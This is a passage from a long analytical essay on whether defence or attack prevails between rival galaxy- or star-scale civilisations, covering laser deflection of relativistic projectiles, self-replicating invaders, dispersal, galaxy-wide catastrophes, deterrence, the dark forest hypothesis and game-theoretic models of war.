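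After detecting the projectile, the defender only has to make it miss. Suppose a laser off to one side hits a one-kilogram projectile travelling at 0.9c when it is one light hour from its target. The projectile will arrive 4,000 seconds later, so to miss by 1,000 km it needs a sideways speed of 250 metres per second. At 0.9c, relativity makes it about 2.3 times as hard to push sideways as it would be at rest, so it needs a sideways momentum of about 570 kilogram-metres per second. Light carries momentum equal to its energy divided by c, so the projectile has to absorb about 1.7 × 10¹¹ joules. The attacker has put nearly 700,000 times as much energy into launching it, since a one-kilogram projectile at 0.9c has as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT, according to *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection*.

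This ratio is the same for a projectile of any mass. The anonymous critique objects that deflecting a billion-kilogram projectile would take about 10²⁰ joules, which is more than a nudge, but the projectile would carry about 10²⁶ joules, a million times as much.

In practice, the laser might need less energy than this. A kilogram of any known material would boil away long before it absorbed 1.7 × 10¹¹ joules. The laser would probably blind the projectile's sensors first, and vapour leaving the heated side would push the projectile harder than the light did. The remains could still hit something as large as a planet, but if they spread out enough, most would miss a habitat a few kilometres wide.

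One way for the attacker to reduce the defender's advantage is to use a projectile that can steer back on course if its sensors still work. If half the projectile's mass is fuel and its exhaust leaves at 10 km/s, it can undo about twelve pushes of this size.

The projectile can also travel with decoys. Suppose there are 100 of them, weighing ten grams each, and the defender can't tell them from the projectile. They double the energy the attacker needs, but give the defender 101 objects to push. If only 1% of the laser light hits an object, the defender needs about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ joules in total to push each one once, compared with the attacker's 2.3 × 10¹⁷. The defender's energy advantage falls from a factor of nearly 700,000 to about 130. If the defender has to push every object thirteen times to exhaust the projectile's fuel, the advantage falls to about 10.

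The defender has the large energy advantage only if it has already built a network of outposts. A laser beside the target has to be aimed using old light, just as an attacker's beam does. To hit a projectile moving at 0.9c when it is one light hour away, the defender must aim using light that left the projectile when it was 19 light hours away. That information is 20 hours old by the time the beam arrives, and the projectile may have swerved. Lasers and sensors stationed far in front of the target, and to the side of the projectile's path, would reduce this delay.

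The defender's advantage also shrinks if the laser hits the projectile closer to its target. At one light second from the target, the attacker has used only 190 times as much energy as the defender needs for one push. Decoys and missed shots at the same rates as before would turn this into a disadvantage, although lasers should miss less often at such short range.

### Invasion fleets and replicators

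Beams and projectiles can only destroy, so an attacker that wants to seize anything has to send machines to the defender's galaxy and stop them there. Invasion is therefore the most direct test of premise 2, and it is also the weakest of Millidge's three kinds of attack.

Stopping takes a great deal of fuel, more than Wiblin suggests in describing the equipment for slowing down as roughly the same amount again as the equipment for speeding up. Even a perfect rocket, which turned all its fuel into light, would need a mass of 4.4 tonnes when it began braking from 0.9c (90% of the speed of light) for every tonne it delivered. A rocket with exhaust at 0.1c would need about 2.5 million tonnes. Arriving at 0.1c would cut this to 2.7 tonnes, but a defender that saw the launch would then have 22.5 million years to prepare.

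A braking rocket also has to point its exhaust towards its destination. Millidge expected a fleet to brake for thousands of years in full view of the defender. According to the anonymous critique, a ship could brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail, a large magnetic field that drags against the thin gas between galaxies, but the sail would give off radiation that the defender could see.

An invading force arrives without factories to supply it, while the defender's are nearby. Millidge therefore thought an attacker would send invaders only after a long bombardment, and that they would be small machines able to copy themselves from local material. If some found an unguarded place, they could build weapons inside the defender's galaxy, where their information about the defender would be centuries or thousands of years old rather than millions of years old.

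*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* considers such replicators the best weapon for war between galaxies. It assumes that each can make ten copies in 5,000 years, so a million would become 10¹⁷ in about 55,000 years. It concludes that a defence must stop every one, because a single survivor could start the process again.

The defender doesn't have to meet that standard. It can miss some replicators on arrival as long as it keeps searching for them inside its galaxy. If they multiply tenfold every 5,000 years, a defender that destroys more than 90% of them in each such period will eventually eliminate them.

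Much faster replicators would be more dangerous. If they doubled every hour, as Omohundro claimed Drexler's tabletop factory could, the defender would have to notice them within hours or days. The heat they must give off while working would make them easier to find, but a sensor one light year away would not detect it for a year, so the defender would need sensors close to every large body that the replicators could use as raw material.

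The attacker also has to trust its own machines. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* calculates that if one copy in 1,000 contains an error, only about 37% of the machines will still match the original after 1,000 generations. Some of the others might multiply without attacking anyone or attack the wrong side. Better error correction could prevent this, and a mature intelligence would presumably have it, so copying errors protect the defender less than continued searching does.

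### Shorter distances

Millidge thought attack and defence would be much more evenly balanced between neighbouring stars, or in a galaxy that rivals had divided among themselves. In 80,000 Hours' *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilisations age* (2023), Anders Sandberg, who studied the far future at Oxford, drew a similar contrast. A missile takes months to reach Mars, which gives its target time to move. In Earth orbit everything is close together and moving fast, so missiles, lasers and debris are very dangerous. Sandberg concluded that war looked unlikely at some scales but not at others.

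He didn't expect safety to increase steadily with distance. Better engines could bring a whole solar system within easy reach, making it hard for rivals there to coexist, while wars across a galaxy might again take too long to organise. Over the largest distances, the expansion of the universe separates galaxies so fast that even light sent from one never reaches the other.

Sandberg's Mars example works for slow missiles but not for the lasers of a mature civilisation. Mars is usually between three and 22 light minutes from Earth. At ten light minutes, a laser could hit the dodging habitat in sixteen shots, and a base fixed to the surface of Mars couldn't dodge at all. An attacker may not need to land on Mars. According to a 2016 article in Nautilus magazine, a full assault between planets would be difficult because of the distance and energy involved, but one side could bomb cargo ships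 and cut off supplies until the other gave up.

Several military writers think near-Earth space already favours attackers. In *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024), the US Space Force major Brian Goodman points out that replacing the 24 satellites needed for worldwide GPS with the latest model would cost about $12 billion. In one experiment, a $420 radio stopped a nearby drone from receiving GPS signals. In 2008 the United States spent $40 million to $60 million to destroy one of its own satellites with a missile. The satellite had cost hundreds of millions, and Goodman describes the ratio between the two costs as at least four to one in favour of offence.

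These ratios don't measure k, because they compare the price of a weapon with the price of its target. To know whether a defender can afford to keep attackers out, one would have to compare the price of the weapon with the price of a defence against it, and the satellite of 2008 had no defences. Goodman also uses "offence dominant" to mean that attack is easier than usual, even if defence is still easier than attack.

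His more relevant reasons are that satellites follow predictable orbits, other countries can track them, and a weapon can reach them quickly. Dispersing satellites helps with some of these problems, even close to Earth. An article in the security magazine Inkstick argues that networks of thousands of small satellites are shifting the balance decisively towards defence, since destroying a few barely affects the service. Goodman replies that not every military task can move to small satellites.

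Goodman also treats the spread of anti-satellite weapons as evidence that governments agree attack is easier. But Townsend (2018) observed in *Space* that beliefs about the balance between attack and defence determine how armed forces plan to fight and what they buy, and that their purchases then reinforce those beliefs. Governments may therefore be buying the weapons because they all believe attack is easier, whether or not it is.

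The importance of distance is a problem for the original argument, because its incumbent and latecomer are in or near the same planetary system. Beams take only minutes or hours to travel between them, and projectiles give little warning. Distance can protect Andromeda very well from the Milky Way but hardly protects the owner of one moon from the owner of a neighbouring moon.

### Massed attacks, unequal sides and unknown physics

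Even over long distances, an attacker might send more projectiles than the defender can handle. If it used 10³⁵ watts and wasted no energy, it could launch nearly 10¹⁸ one-kilogram projectiles every second, or about 9 million per second at each of 100 billion star systems. Millidge suggested that lasers around a star might deal with hundreds or thousands a second, which would be far too few.

The defender would be short of lasers and sensors, though, not energy. If 1% of the light hit its target, pushing 9 million projectiles per second, once each, would take less than a millionth of the Sun's output. A defender with enough warning could build the lasers.

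An attacker that sent all 10¹⁸ projectiles to one system would still overwhelm it, because pushing them aside would take about 40,000 times the Sun's output. As with the mountain passes, the defender can't save a system that the attacker singles out, but it can keep so little in each system that the attacker uses up far more than it destroys.

The anonymous critique calls Millidge's argument circular because he assumes the two sides are equal. That assumption is reasonable for measuring k, but it means the result doesn't automatically apply to unequal rivals. If k were 10, a civilisation with one galaxy could hold off a rival with nine, but not a rival that had spent a billion years collecting twenty and could combine their strength. However, the great distances between those twenty galaxies would make it hard for them to coordinate.

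Strong defence also takes preparation. Millidge thought that a surprise attack by beams could destroy most of a young civilisation's industry while it was still around stars and planets. Wiblin applies this to humanity, which lives on one planet whose orbit any advanced civilisation could predict. He takes the Earth's survival so far as good evidence that no hostile galaxy-scale civilisation is near enough to have attacked it.

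All these calculations could fail if known physics is incomplete. An attacker that could send one end of a wormhole to another galaxy would have a supply line of almost no length, and engines that needed no exhaust would make an invasion much harder to see. But a network of wormholes would also let defenders send forces to any threatened system at once. There is no general physical reason to expect new discoveries to favour one side. Millidge's conclusion therefore depends on there being no faster travel, as he said himself, and also on there being no chain reaction, such as vacuum decay, that could spread through a galaxy by itself.

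### What dispersal costs

A civilisation that wants to be safe from beams can't keep most of its industry around stars. Millidge recommended lifting the hydrogen out of them and storing it in billions of moving habitats as fuel for fusion reactors. Removing all the gas from a star like the Sun takes about as much energy as the star radiates in tens of millions of years. Unless the defender had a much larger source of power than the star, an enemy in Andromeda could see the work begin and hit the star long before it was finished.

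The habitats would also use fuel to keep changing course. One unpredictable change every few million years might be enough to avoid beams from Andromeda, but a habitat would have to change course at least every eight years to avoid beams from a rival 4.2 light years away. It could make much smaller changes against the nearer rival, since a change of one metre per second would still leave the attacker with about 780,000 places to aim.

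Slower communication may be the greatest disadvantage of spreading out for intelligences. Light crosses a computer one kilometre wide in about three millionths of a second. If the parts of a mind were in habitats one light year apart, each message between them would take a year, about ten trillion times as long. A dispersed civilisation could still have a fast mind in each habitat, but not a single fast mind that used the resources of them all. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Sandberg pointed out that one side of an intergalactic civilisation might make an agreement with aliens that the other side would not hear about for a billion years. Different parts could therefore make contradictory promises.

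Millidge counted these as drawbacks but thought they were worth accepting. They also affect k, because whatever a defender gives up for safety counts as defending effort. Suppose dispersal reduces a galaxy's useful output by 20%, and a rival would need only 1% of its own output to run the beams that make dispersal necessary. The rival could not conquer the galaxy, but it could make the defender give up twenty times as much as it used itself.

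The rival might not intend a threat. Millidge noted that an array built to send power between stars could also serve as a weapon, so a cautious neighbour might disperse as soon as it saw one.

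## Weapons that destroy without conquering

A civilisation might scatter its industry because a neighbour has built a large laser array. The neighbour could burn anything that stayed still in the civilisation's star systems but could not occupy them, so the civilisation has not lost any territory. Premise 2 compares holding a resource with seizing it, so it can be true even when the holder is in great danger.

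### When destroying takes less than seizing

France could not have occupied the Soviet Union in 1972, but it had just sent out a submarine whose missiles could destroy several Soviet cities. Nuclear weapons also changed what counts as a successful defence. An army that stops 95 of 100 tanks at its border has won the battle, but if 100 warheads are each aimed at a different city, a missile defence that stops 95 of them still loses five cities.

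Destroying a target is easier than conquering it, mainly because the attacker doesn't have to supply an occupying force or, in space, slow down on arrival. A factory also works only while thousands of parts stay in the right arrangement, and almost any large explosion will disturb them.

Raw matter is much harder to destroy than machinery. Bombing a moon wrecks the factories but leaves the ore, which may be all that a mature latecomer wants. Suppose an incumbent has 100 units guarding a moon, and capturing its factories in working order would take 300, so k is 3 for the factories. If destroying the factories and guards by bombardment takes 20 units, and settling the empty moon takes another 10, the latecomer needs 30 units to get the ore, so k is 0.3 for the ore.

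An attacker who can destroy the guards around raw material can then move in and take it. An incumbent that lives on raw material therefore needs a defensive advantage against destruction as well as capture. A civilisation dispersed through a galaxy may have one, for the reasons Millidge gave, but the owner of a single moon probably doesn't. Human cities are a little safer in this respect, because a conqueror who burned one would lose most of what made it worth having.

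### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He regards it as luck that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

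Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve problems that need every state's cooperation, and people have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

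The easy bomb is dangerous because almost anyone could use it. Between two rival intelligences, the vulnerability Bostrom calls "safe first strike" matters more. In this case, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. If a first strike would destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, even two intelligences that could each repel any invasion might attack for fear of being struck first.

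A technological ceiling could make this situation permanent. A vulnerability lasts until somebody develops an affordable protection, so it would never close if physics allowed no protection.

### Catastrophes that could spread through a galaxy

JordanStone (2025), who described himself as a PhD student, argued in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that spreading to other stars would increase the danger from such weapons. He accepted that settling other stars protects a species from an asteroid or a nuclear war, but argued that every new settlement is also another place where a disaster that can cross a galaxy might start.

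One candidate is a self-replicating machine that looks for civilisations and destroys them. Nobody has built one, though no known law of physics forbids it. Stone thought such machines were certainly possible and gave them a 75% chance of ending a galactic civilisation if released. He could not imagine a defence against a machine that studied defences and redesigned itself to beat them. But a defender could redesign its defences too, and would have the resources of every system the machines had not yet reached.

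Strange matter is a hypothetical substance made of loose quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. If it is more stable than ordinary matter, a droplet of it might convert whatever it touched into more strange matter. Nobody has observed any, and a droplet with a positive electric charge would repel atomic nuclei instead of absorbing them. The conversion would also need a way to cross the space between stars. Stone put the chance that this danger is real at 20%.

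Vacuum decay would be the worst of the three. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and if one spot dropped to a lower state, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy every structure it reached. Current particle physics measurements allow for this but suggest it would almost never happen by itself. Cosmic rays have collided for billions of years at energies far above those of any human machine without triggering it.

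Stone gave vacuum decay a 50% chance of being possible, relying partly on a survey. A commenter pointed out that the survey's respondents thought it much less likely that anyone could cause the decay. Stone answered that sufficiently advanced technology can cause anything the laws of physics permit. The commenter replied that those laws permit a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter to make one from.

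Stone rated ten candidates on whether they are possible and whether they could end a galactic civilisation. He called all his percentages guesses, and no candidate scored 100% on both. Self-replicating machines are probably possible, but a civilisation might be able to stop them. Vacuum decay would be unstoppable once it began, but there may be no way to start it.

### Small risks and many actors

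Stone's main argument is that small risks add up across many actors. In the version on LessWrong, another discussion site, he imagined potentially hundreds of thousands of independent actors. If a million actors each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of setting off a disaster, the combined chance would be about one in a thousand per year. Over 1,000 years, the chance of disaster would be about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and over 5,000 years it would exceed 99%.

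In a comment, the philosopher Toby Ord offered a model that includes the benefit of having spare planets. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. Survivors resettle the lost planets, so civilisation ends only if all the planets fail in the same century or one of them destroys the rest. A civilisation with one planet has about a 10% chance of ending in a century. The risk is lowest with about six planets, at roughly seven in a million, and rises to 63% with a million planets.

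These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If there is only a 10% chance that physics allows the disaster at all, its total probability cannot exceed 10%, however many settlements there are. Stone replies that he has several candidate disasters and has probably missed more than half of the real ones.

The actors may not be independent either. Suppose all million settlements use the same design of government, which has a 99% chance of being perfectly safe. If the design is unsafe, each settlement has a one in ten million chance of causing the disaster each year. The average risk per settlement is still one in a billion a year, but the chance of disaster within 1,000 years falls from 63% to about 1%.

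If the total yearly risk started at one in a thousand and halved every century, the chance of a disaster ever happening would be about 18%. The risk might well fall near the technological ceiling, because a civilisation that already knew the physics would have less reason to run a dangerous experiment. Even at the speed of light, a disaster could also take 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so the 63% is the chance that one has started somewhere, not that it has reached everyone.

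The assumption about motive is the hardest to judge. Anyone who started vacuum decay would die in it, so an intelligence that pursued gain, as premise 4 assumes, would not start it on purpose. Stone thought the most likely motive was a wish to end suffering on a vast scale. Destruction could also happen by accident, for example if someone released self-replicating machines as an ordinary weapon and lost control of them. The calculation is a good reason to take tiny risks seriously where many actors can each destroy everyone, but not to believe any particular figure, because nobody knows whether the yearly chance is one in a billion, a thousand times that, or zero.

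### Peace through deterrence

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could have stopped most of the other's missiles, but deterrence kept both from launching them. A good defence stops an attack regardless of who launches it or why. Deterrence works only if the victim could identify the attacker, and if the attacker expects the victim's weapons to survive the first strike and values what it would lose in retaliation. It can't prevent an accidental attack, and it does little against a party that is willing to die.

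Janne Korhonen's *MAD with aliens?* (2013) examines whether deterrence would work between civilisations around different stars. An attacker that wants to escape punishment must find every important target, hit each one hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and face no third civilisation willing to punish it. If the attacker is 95% sure of each condition, it still has an 18.5% chance of being punished, and at 90% the chance is 34%. To get the risk below 1%, it would have to be about 99.75% sure of each.

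Korhonen compared this with nuclear planning on Earth, where one study treated the loss of any ten cities as enough to deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 8% of the population, so an 18.5% chance of losing everything is a larger expected loss than losing all ten. But the 18.5% figure assumes that the four conditions are independent. An attacker that is good at finding hidden habitats is probably good at destroying them too, and if all four conditions always held or failed together, 95% certainty of each would leave a risk of only 5%.

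Survivors would be a lasting problem for the attacker. Korhonen calculated that 5,000 people whose numbers grew by 1% a year could repopulate the Earth in little more than 700 years. At that rate it would take about 1,400 years, but both periods are short compared with the age of a civilisation that attacks to secure its distant future. Self-replicating factories could recover in a tiny fraction of that time, so the attacker would have to destroy every one.

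Distance makes retaliation safer to prepare. An attack between stars takes years or centuries to arrive, so neither side has to keep weapons ready to fire within minutes, as the Cold War powers did. But distance also makes retaliation harder to carry out. An aggressor that lives in moving habitats can dodge a reply as easily as a defender can dodge an attack, so the dispersal that strengthens defence can also weaken deterrence. An aggressor might also hide its identity by launching from an empty system or using self-replicating machines that carry no sign of who built them.

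### The dark forest

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) imagines a universe in which deterrence fails completely. Civilisations hide like hunters in a forest at night, and each destroys any other it finds. A summary quoted by the news site Mind Matters (2021) names two of the novel's assumptions. "Chains of suspicion" arise because neither side can be sure that the other is peaceful, or that the other considers it peaceful. "Technological explosion" means that a weak neighbour might become dangerous before anyone could respond. Even a benevolent civilisation might therefore attack first.

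Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argued that any advanced alien civilisation humans met would probably be an artificial general intelligence. He used the dark forest as one of two reasons to think it would threaten human survival.

The hypothesis holds only if an attack takes few resources, destroys the victim completely and can't be traced. If attacking took large resources, leaving a distant stranger alone would often be the better choice. If the victim could retaliate, or others could trace the attack, attacking would be more dangerous than staying quiet. Millidge denies that an attack on a civilisation spread across a galaxy would take few resources or destroy it completely. Korhonen denies that an attacker could be confident of leaving no survivors and no witnesses. He adds that an apparently weak civilisation might be a decoy, built to make hostile ones reveal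 themselves.

These replies are much weaker for a young civilisation on one planet, because a single projectile could destroy it. The fear of a technological explosion, however, applies only while one side can still improve, so it disappears once both civilisations have reached the technological ceiling.

Jebari and Asker argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024) that a crowded universe is a reason for hope. If humans found one civilisation nearby, there would probably be many more unseen. Something may then be preventing attacks, and two civilisations that both believed this could avoid a war caused by mutual fear. The argument doesn't identify what prevents the attacks, and hiding might explain the quiet equally well.

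In *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), the computer scientist Harvey Dam gives the most exact treatment of unseen neighbours. Dam considers an agent that wants to survive as long as possible and has located another agent. The first agent can strike, collaborate or do neither. Ten of the sixteen earlier treatments that Dam examined assume that everyone who might act is already known.

In one example, the other agent is certain to attack. Over three steps, an agent that strikes can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 steps on average, compared with 1.91 for an agent that does nothing, so striking looks better. But an unseen third party might punish an agent that strikes or help one that holds back. Dam proves that striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice only if the agent puts the chance that any unseen party will act at about 44.5% or less. If 200 steps follow the first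 instead of two, that limit falls to about 4%.

Above the limit, striking may still be the best choice, depending on what the agent believes about the unseen parties. Collaborating and doing nothing have limits of the same kind, which are always below one half when the agent assumes nothing about the unseen parties. Dam doesn't recommend any course of action. The proof shows that fear of the located neighbour alone doesn't justify shooting first, but not that the forest is safe.

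### Threats from a party that could not conquer

A party that can destroy a resource but not seize it may still profit by threatening to destroy it. Suppose a latecomer could wreck a moon's factories, worth 1,000 units to the incumbent, with a bombardment that uses up 20 units. It demands 100 units to leave them alone. If the incumbent believes the threat, it loses less by complying.

Carrying out the threat would use up 20 units and gain the latecomer nothing if it had no use for the ruins. An incumbent that knows this may refuse the demand. The latecomer could try to commit itself by rewriting its program so that it must attack if refused, and letting the incumbent inspect the program. But the incumbent could rewrite itself never to give in. If each does so before learning what the other has done, the latecomer destroys the factories, although both sides wanted to avoid this.

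Paying also encourages further demands. According to the Anglo-Saxon Chronicle, the English paid a Scandinavian fleet 10,000 pounds of silver in 991 to stop its raids, and by 1012 the price had reached 48,000. If ten neighbours each demanded 100 units, an incumbent that paid them all would hand over everything its moon was worth. Paying would keep the peace, but the incumbent would gain little from holding the moon.

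Destructive power can also protect the weak. North Korea could not win a war against the United States, but its nuclear weapons make any attempt to remove its government very dangerous. A small intelligence that could not stop a larger one from invading its moon might survive the same way, provided its weapons outlasted a first strike.

### Whether one authority should control the weapons

Deterrence becomes harder as more parties hold the weapons. When only two have them, the victim of an attack knows who fired, but among a thousand it may not, and one of the thousand may not care about punishment. If there is also no defence, the only option left is to limit who has the weapons, which requires somebody able to stop everyone else. Bostrom wrote that protecting a vulnerable world in general would take far stronger policing and global governance, and that easily made weapons of mass destruction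 would call for real-time surveillance of everyone. He presented this as one consideration among several, not as a settled case for world government.

Stone asked for even more: a governing system that would travel with or ahead of the settlers, know every route to a galaxy-wide disaster, watch for all of them and be impossible to overthrow. He admitted that this amounts to a description of God. He would ban interstellar travel until somebody had solved the problem.

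In a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted the common premise that small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage. He had yet to see anyone show a data series with that trend. He also warned that policy made for very unlikely, extreme cases can turn out badly.

The same calculation applies to the authority. If a single ruler prevented every disaster but had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of becoming a tyrant, the chance of tyranny within 1,000 years would be 63%, the same as the chance of disaster among the million settlements. Some would prefer tyranny to the end of everything, but if nobody can overthrow the authority, nobody can correct the mistake.

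One authority also could not police a galaxy from its centre, because news from the edge would take about 50,000 years to arrive. It would need an enforcer in every star system, able to act alone. If the enforcers differed, a million of them would bring back the problem of many independent actors, but if they were identical, one hidden flaw could affect them all.

Ord suggested giving fewer settlements the means to cause a galaxy-wide disaster. Some could be unstaffed machines that collect energy, and others could house people in virtual worlds with no way to affect anything outside. This would need less constant policing than a million fully equipped civilisations, but somebody would still have to make sure none of the settlements acquired such equipment later.

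## Whether a defence advantage makes attack unprofitable

A latecomer that wants the moon intact must seize it from its guards. If each unit of defence takes several units of attack to overcome, premise 2 holds, and the rest of the argument depends on premise 4. Both sides pursue gain and can judge the odds, so the latecomer should see that it would lose more than it gained by attacking, and stay away.

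But a high k doesn't guarantee this. The latecomer chooses how much to risk, and the incumbent chooses how few guards to keep. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

### A contest over one moon

Economists often describe such struggles with a formula that Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study lobbying. Let V be the value of the moon, A the units the latecomer spends on attack and D the units the incumbent spends on defence. Neither side gets its spending back. The latecomer wins with probability A/(A + kD), so the two sides have an even chance when A is k times D. In earlier examples, an attacking force even slightly larger than that always won, but here extra units only improve the odds.

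The results below are calculated from this formula, not taken from a published study. Suppose both sides choose how much to spend at the same time. The latecomer's expected gain is V × A/(A + kD) − A. This is largest when one more unit of attack raises the expected prize by exactly one unit, which happens when VkD/(A + kD)² = 1. The same reasoning for the incumbent gives VkA/(A + kD)² = 1. Both conditions hold only if A equals D, so each side spends Vk/(1 + k)². The latecomer wins with probability 1/(1 + k) and expects a net gain of V/(1 + k)².

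That gain is positive for every finite k. For a moon worth 100 units, the figures are as follows.

| k | Each side spends | Latecomer's chance of winning | Latecomer's expected gain | Incumbent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 25% | 6.3 | 56.3 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 9% | 0.8 | 82.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1% | 0.01 | 98.0 |

At a k of 10, the latecomer loses ten times out of eleven but still gains on average, because the incumbent keeps too little defence to deter an attack. The incumbent has 8.3 units of defence, so the first unit of attack gives the latecomer about a 1.2% chance of winning 100 units, an expected gain of 1.2 units. If the incumbent had 10 units, the expected gain from that first unit would only just match the unit used, and an attack would not be worthwhile. But an incumbent that expected no attack would have no reason to keep 10 units of defence.

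The fuel for the journey might exceed a gain of 0.8 units. Even then, this version of the contest wouldn't settle into peace, because if the incumbent expected the latecomer to stay at home, it would stand down its guards, and attacking would become profitable again.

### When the incumbent arms first

An incumbent that has held a moon for a thousand years already has its defences in place, and a latecomer can inspect them before deciding whether to attack. Against a defence D, the latecomer does best to spend √(VkD) − kD, which falls to zero when D reaches V/k. If the defence is any stronger, every attack makes a loss on average.

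When k is 10, the incumbent must spend 10 units, a tenth of the moon's value, to reach that point. This is 1.7 units more than it spent when both sides chose at once, but there is no attack, so it keeps 90 units instead of an expected 82.6.

Deterring every attack is the incumbent's best choice only when k is 2 or more. If it spends D, less than the V/k needed for full deterrence, its expected payoff is √(kVD) − D, which is largest when D is kV/4. That equals V/k when k is 2. When k is below 2, full deterrence would take more than half the moon's value, and the incumbent does better to keep fewer guards and risk losing. When k is 1, it spends 25 units and loses half the time.

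A defence advantage can make attack unprofitable, provided the defence is visible and hard to withdraw. Hiding the guards completely would return both sides to the first contest, where attack is profitable. An incumbent that relies on concealment in battle might therefore reveal how many guards it has but not where they are. It would also do better with fortifications cut into rock than with mobile forces, because a latecomer could wait for mobile forces to leave.

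The defence needed to deter an attack depends on how much the attacker values the moon. If the latecomer is running out of fuel and values the moon at 300 units, the incumbent needs 30 units of defence to deter it at a k of 10. Complete deterrence is then the incumbent's best choice only if k is at least 6, which is twice the ratio of the latecomer's valuation to the incumbent's. A long journey reduces the defence needed. If the crossing uses up 25 units, 2.5 units of defence are enough at the same k to deter a latecomer that values the moon at 100.

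The prospect of damage to the prize also helps the defender, at least when both sides want what the fighting would ruin. If war would destroy half the moon's value, 5 units of defence are enough to deter an attack at a k of 10. The incumbent would lose half the value even if it won, so it has more reason to prevent the attack, and complete deterrence is its best choice at any k above about 0.54. But a latecomer that wants only the ore loses nothing if the factories are destroyed, so that damage doesn't deter it.

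Two economic models from 1995 describe how parties behave when no authority protects property. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Jack Hirshleifer let each party divide its resources between production and fighting. In his model, such a society is stable only if doubling the effort put into fighting less than doubles the odds of winning, and if incomes stay high enough for survival. The formula above is on the edge of this stable range, because doubling the attack exactly doubles the odds. A peace that holds for one moon might not last if winners kept putting their gains into further attacks.

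Hirshleifer treated attack and defence as the same activity. Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim separated them in *Swords or Plowshares?*, where parties can build offensive weapons, fortifications or both. Their model has a peaceful outcome in which everyone builds fortifications and nobody builds weapons. It arises when weapons do poorly against fortifications and when raiders destroy enough of what they seize. This result agrees with the calculation for an incumbent that arms first.

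### Why there is usually a better deal than war

Both sides waste resources in these contests, even when one of them gains. When k is 10, they use up 16.5 units fighting over a moon worth 100, so both would be better off if the incumbent gave the latecomer two units to go away and neither side armed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this waste the central puzzle about war. He asked why rational opponents don't avoid it by agreeing beforehand on something like the result they expect.

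Suppose the moon is worth 100 units, the latecomer has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. War is worth 50 units to the latecomer (60 − 10) and 30 to the incumbent (40 − 10). Any split that gives the latecomer between 50 and 70 units is better than war for both. Fearon proved that such a range always exists if the sides can divide the prize finely, neither likes gambling, and each recognises that there is one true chance of victory.

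Peace therefore doesn't require a defence advantage, since the incumbent in this example is the weaker side and a peaceful split is still possible. k has more influence on how much each side gets than on whether they can agree. Using the figures from the first table, the latecomer's share in a peaceful split is between 25 and 75 units when k is 1, so an incumbent with no defence advantage might live in peace after giving away half its moon. When k is 10, the latecomer's share is between about 1 and 17 units.

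Fearon gives three reasons why rational opponents might miss such a deal. They may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal. The third reason, which he finds less plausible, is that they may be unable to divide the prize.

Private information matters when each side is too hopeful. Suppose the latecomer puts its chance of winning at 60% and the incumbent puts its own at 65%. The latecomer won't accept less than 50 units and the incumbent won't accept less than 55, but there are only 100 to share. Fearon takes from the economist John Harsanyi the principle that two rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. On that principle, perfect reasoners who told each other everything would not disagree about their chances.

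But each side can get better terms by seeming stronger than it is, so neither has reason to believe the other's claims. Even evidence that would prove a claim can be too dangerous to share. Before the war of 1904, Japan couldn't convince Russia that its army was good just by saying so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A self-improving intelligence with a new weapon would have the same problem.

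One side may also fight to influence onlookers. Fearon suggests that a small country may resist a much larger one, as Finland resisted the Soviet Union, to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. An incumbent that expected many latecomers might fight hard for a nearly worthless asteroid for the same reason.

Indivisible prizes are rarer than they seem. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which two princes couldn't share. But the losing side could have received something else in return, and in principle the two sides could have drawn lots. Fearon notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war.

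A lottery that gave the latecomer a 60% chance of the whole moon would be worth 60 units to it, 10 more than war. But the loser of the draw might fight anyway. For this reason, Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that wars over indivisible prizes happen because the two sides can't trust each other to keep an agreement.

A first-strike advantage can also make every deal impossible to keep. If the latecomer has a 60% chance of winning when it attacks first but only 35% when the incumbent does, it needs at least 50 units to accept peace. The incumbent has a 65% chance of winning when it strikes first, so it needs at least 55. Together they need at least 105 units, which is more than there is to divide. Fearon compares such rivals to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

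### Fighting a rival before it catches up

Preventive war is the commitment problem most relevant to an incumbent and a latecomer. An incumbent that is much stronger now may expect the latecomer to reach the same technological ceiling soon. The latecomer could promise to make the same concessions when it is strong as it would make today, but nobody could enforce that promise.

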